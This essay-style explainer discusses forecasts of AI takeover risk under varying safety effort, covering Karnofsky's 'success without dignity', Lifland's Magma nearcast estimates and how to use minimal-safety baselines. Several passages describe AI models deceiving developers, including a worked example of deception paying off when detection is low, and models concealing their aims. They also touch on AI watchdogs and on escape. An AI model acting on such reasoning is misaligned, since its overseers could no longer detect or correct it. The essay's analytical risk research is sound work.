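Both sides of the debate may overstate how much effort matters. If the risks in the invented example were 30%, 25% and 20%, the overall risk would be 24.5% with the original chances and 27% in the hurried race. Two forecasters could then disagree sharply about how developers will behave and still give similar overall estimates.

Karnofsky has argued that humanity could avoid AI takeover without trying very hard. He calls this "success without dignity", in reply to Yudkowsky, who had used "dignity" to mean how well people try to prevent catastrophe, even if they fail. Karnofsky put the chance of avoiding takeover at more than 10% even if safety research hardly grew, and in 2025 he estimated roughly even odds if humanity were reckless.

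His argument begins with AI systems about as capable as people. Making these systems do what their developers intend might be easy. A model trained on huge amounts of human writing may already be able to work out what people mean by an instruction, so a little more training might be enough to make it act accordingly.

Companies might also take useful precautions for ordinary reasons. They could test their models intensively because they fear lawsuits, or train AI "watchdogs" to point out dangers in other models. They might find a way to reward honesty by training a model on its internal computation, though this could teach the model to hide its aims instead.

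If these methods worked well enough, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones. They might then discover an alignment method inexpensive enough for everyone to use, or demonstrate the danger clearly enough to persuade governments to impose strict rules. They could also fix so many security flaws that even a very capable AI would struggle to escape. Karnofsky compared imperfect precautions to a mosquito net with holes, which may still prevent malaria.

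Karnofsky still thinks effort matters. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he rejects the idea that people will definitely fail unless they carry out a special plan. He thinks a careless world could get lucky and a careful one could still fail, so every improvement helps.

Critics can point out that part of Karnofsky's argument depends on how developers trained models at the time. Models then learned mostly by predicting text, with little training based on rewards. Karnofsky expected this to change for the worse, and developers have since relied much more on rewards.

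He also considered three reasons why success might be unlikely:

- AI systems could become far more capable than people before anyone has aligned a system of roughly human ability.
- It may be hard to build even a human-level system that lacks ambitious aims of its own.
- A few misaligned systems might win even if aligned ones greatly outnumbered them.

He thought each of the three objections was less than 50% likely to be right. But if each had an independent 40% chance, there would be a 78% chance that at least one was right. This doesn't mean a 78% chance of takeover, since people might still overcome the problem, and the three objections are probably related. But the whole argument can be likely to fail even if each objection is unlikely to be right.

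Lifland and a co-author questioned one of the low-effort precautions when they extended a nearcast by Karnofsky. Karnofsky had suggested that slightly raising the chance of catching deception could discourage it, especially if developers penalized deception more heavily when it was harder to detect. They replied that developers might not know how much deception they were missing.

Suppose a deceptive action earns a model 10 points if nobody notices. A developer that thinks it catches half of these actions sets the penalty at 20 points, so it expects the model to lose 5 points on average by deceiving. But if the developer catches only 5%, the model gains 8.5 points on average. A much larger penalty could discourage deception, but might also stop the model from doing useful work, because developers sometimes mistake honest behaviour for deception.

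### Two estimates of what extra effort would achieve

In Lifland and his co-author's version of the nearcast, Magma expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. It has six months to two years to make its systems safer before a competitor is likely to deploy transformative AI.

Lifland gave Magma a 25% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and thought his answer would probably fall within 10–50% after a few months of full-time work on the question. His co-author gave it 56%, and thought the same amount of work would probably put his answer within 42–78%.

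To gauge how much a twofold change in effort to reduce AI risk would matter, they then estimated the effect of losing half of the people working on the problem, adjusted for talent, because this was easier to imagine than doubling the number. Lifland thought it would remove 3% of the chance of success, lowering his estimate from 25% to about 24.3%. His co-author thought it would remove 0.4%, a drop from 56% to about 55.8%. They expected the effect of doubling to be related but did not estimate it separately.

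Lifland thought success depended mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which people can't control. His co-author's calculation illustrates this. It starts with a 10–60% chance that AI will do what its developers intend without months of special work, in which case extra effort makes no difference. If that chance is 35%, effort can matter in at most the other 65% of cases, and in some of those alignment may be too hard for any realistic amount of work.

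However, this exercise assumes that Magma is fairly cautious and has at least six months to act. Lifland said he might be much more pessimistic without those conditions. The estimates therefore measure the value of having more people work on the problem, not how much worse a careless Magma would do.

The difference between minimal and strong effort could also be much larger than a doubling. If each doubling increased the chance of success by 3% of its previous value, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in effort, would raise Lifland's 25% to about 34%. That would be a small return, but there is no good reason to expect every doubling to have the same effect. A larger field might discover a method that a smaller one would miss, or it might run out of useful work.

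Lifland's 2026 estimates make the choice of plan look much more important, since the chance he gives of avoiding takeover rises from 25% under Plan D to 72% under Plan A. The two sets of estimates are compatible, because adding researchers to a rushed project is different from giving researchers several more years. A forecaster who measures effort only by the size of the safety field could therefore miss the most important precautions.

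Effort matters most if alignment is difficult but not hopeless. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly agrees in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the plan makes sense only if alignment is hard enough to require it but easy enough to solve before the agreement collapses. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment is easy at any level of effort and a 30% chance that it is impossible in time. Even perfect precautions could then only reduce the risk from 70% to 30%.

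### How to use a minimal-safety baseline

A minimal-safety baseline can help to test a policy, study a mechanism or make a conditional forecast. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* deliberately leaves British policy intervention out of its scenarios so that officials can test possible policies against them. This is a sensible use of a no-action baseline, because officials have to compare a policy with a world without it to know what it would achieve.

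A few rules help prevent misunderstandings:

- Describe effort in terms of actions. "Developers penalise visible deception but never delay a release" is clearer than "developers make little effort". Even Plan D's 1% of resources could mean a large budget spent on the wrong problem.
- Say whether each assumption is a prediction, a recommendation or a simplification. Richard Ngo, who helped critique *AI 2040*, objected that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism.
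- Consider other levels of effort as well, and what would have to happen for each to go well. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, does this for four scenarios, according to *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*.
- Estimate how likely the assumed level of effort is before drawing conclusions about overall risk, and give the date of the estimate.

The risk estimate for each level of safety effort should also describe the situations in which developers would choose that level. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that minimal effort carries a 10% risk of takeover if it is easy and a 90% risk if it is hard. In a thought experiment where developers make minimal effort in both cases, whatever they would really choose, the risk is 50%.

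But developers might be more careful when they can see that alignment is hard. Suppose they make only a minimal effort 60% of the time if alignment is easy and 20% of the time if it is hard. Alignment would then be easy in three quarters of the minimal-effort cases. The risk across all minimal-effort cases would average 30%, so a forecaster who used 50% in the formula would overstate the danger.

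This correction depends on developers being able to tell when alignment is hard. If models conceal their aims so well that a hard problem looks easy, developers will be no more careful when alignment is hard, and the risk under minimal effort will stay at 50%. If hard problems looked easier than easy ones, the risk would be above 50%. Whether warning signs will be visible, which is disputed, therefore affects both the chance of minimal effort and the risk if effort is minimal.

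The most common mistake is to quote a conditional result as an overall probability, for example by reporting Cotra's "more likely than not" without her three assumptions. In the formula, evidence that developers are careful lowers the chance of minimal effort but doesn't change the risk if effort is minimal.

Another mistake is to count the same precautions twice. Suppose a forecaster calculates 26% in the invented example, then halves it because developers have begun to monitor their models' reasoning. If the moderate and strong levels of effort already included this monitoring, the 13% estimate is too low. A forecaster should account for how likely developers are to take a precaution when setting the chance of each level of effort, and for how well it would work when estimating the risk at that level.

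Pessimists can also count a danger twice. If the 60% risk under minimal effort already assumes a race, they shouldn't add more risk because developers are racing. Similarly, Lifland's 28% is the risk if governments attempt Plan A, so it should already allow for the chance that the international agreement collapses or seriously weakens before 2040. In the comments on Mowshowitz's post, someone who appears to have co-written *AI 2040* put that chance at about 50%. A forecaster who wants to treat collapse separately would need one estimate of the risk if the agreement lasts and another if it doesn't.
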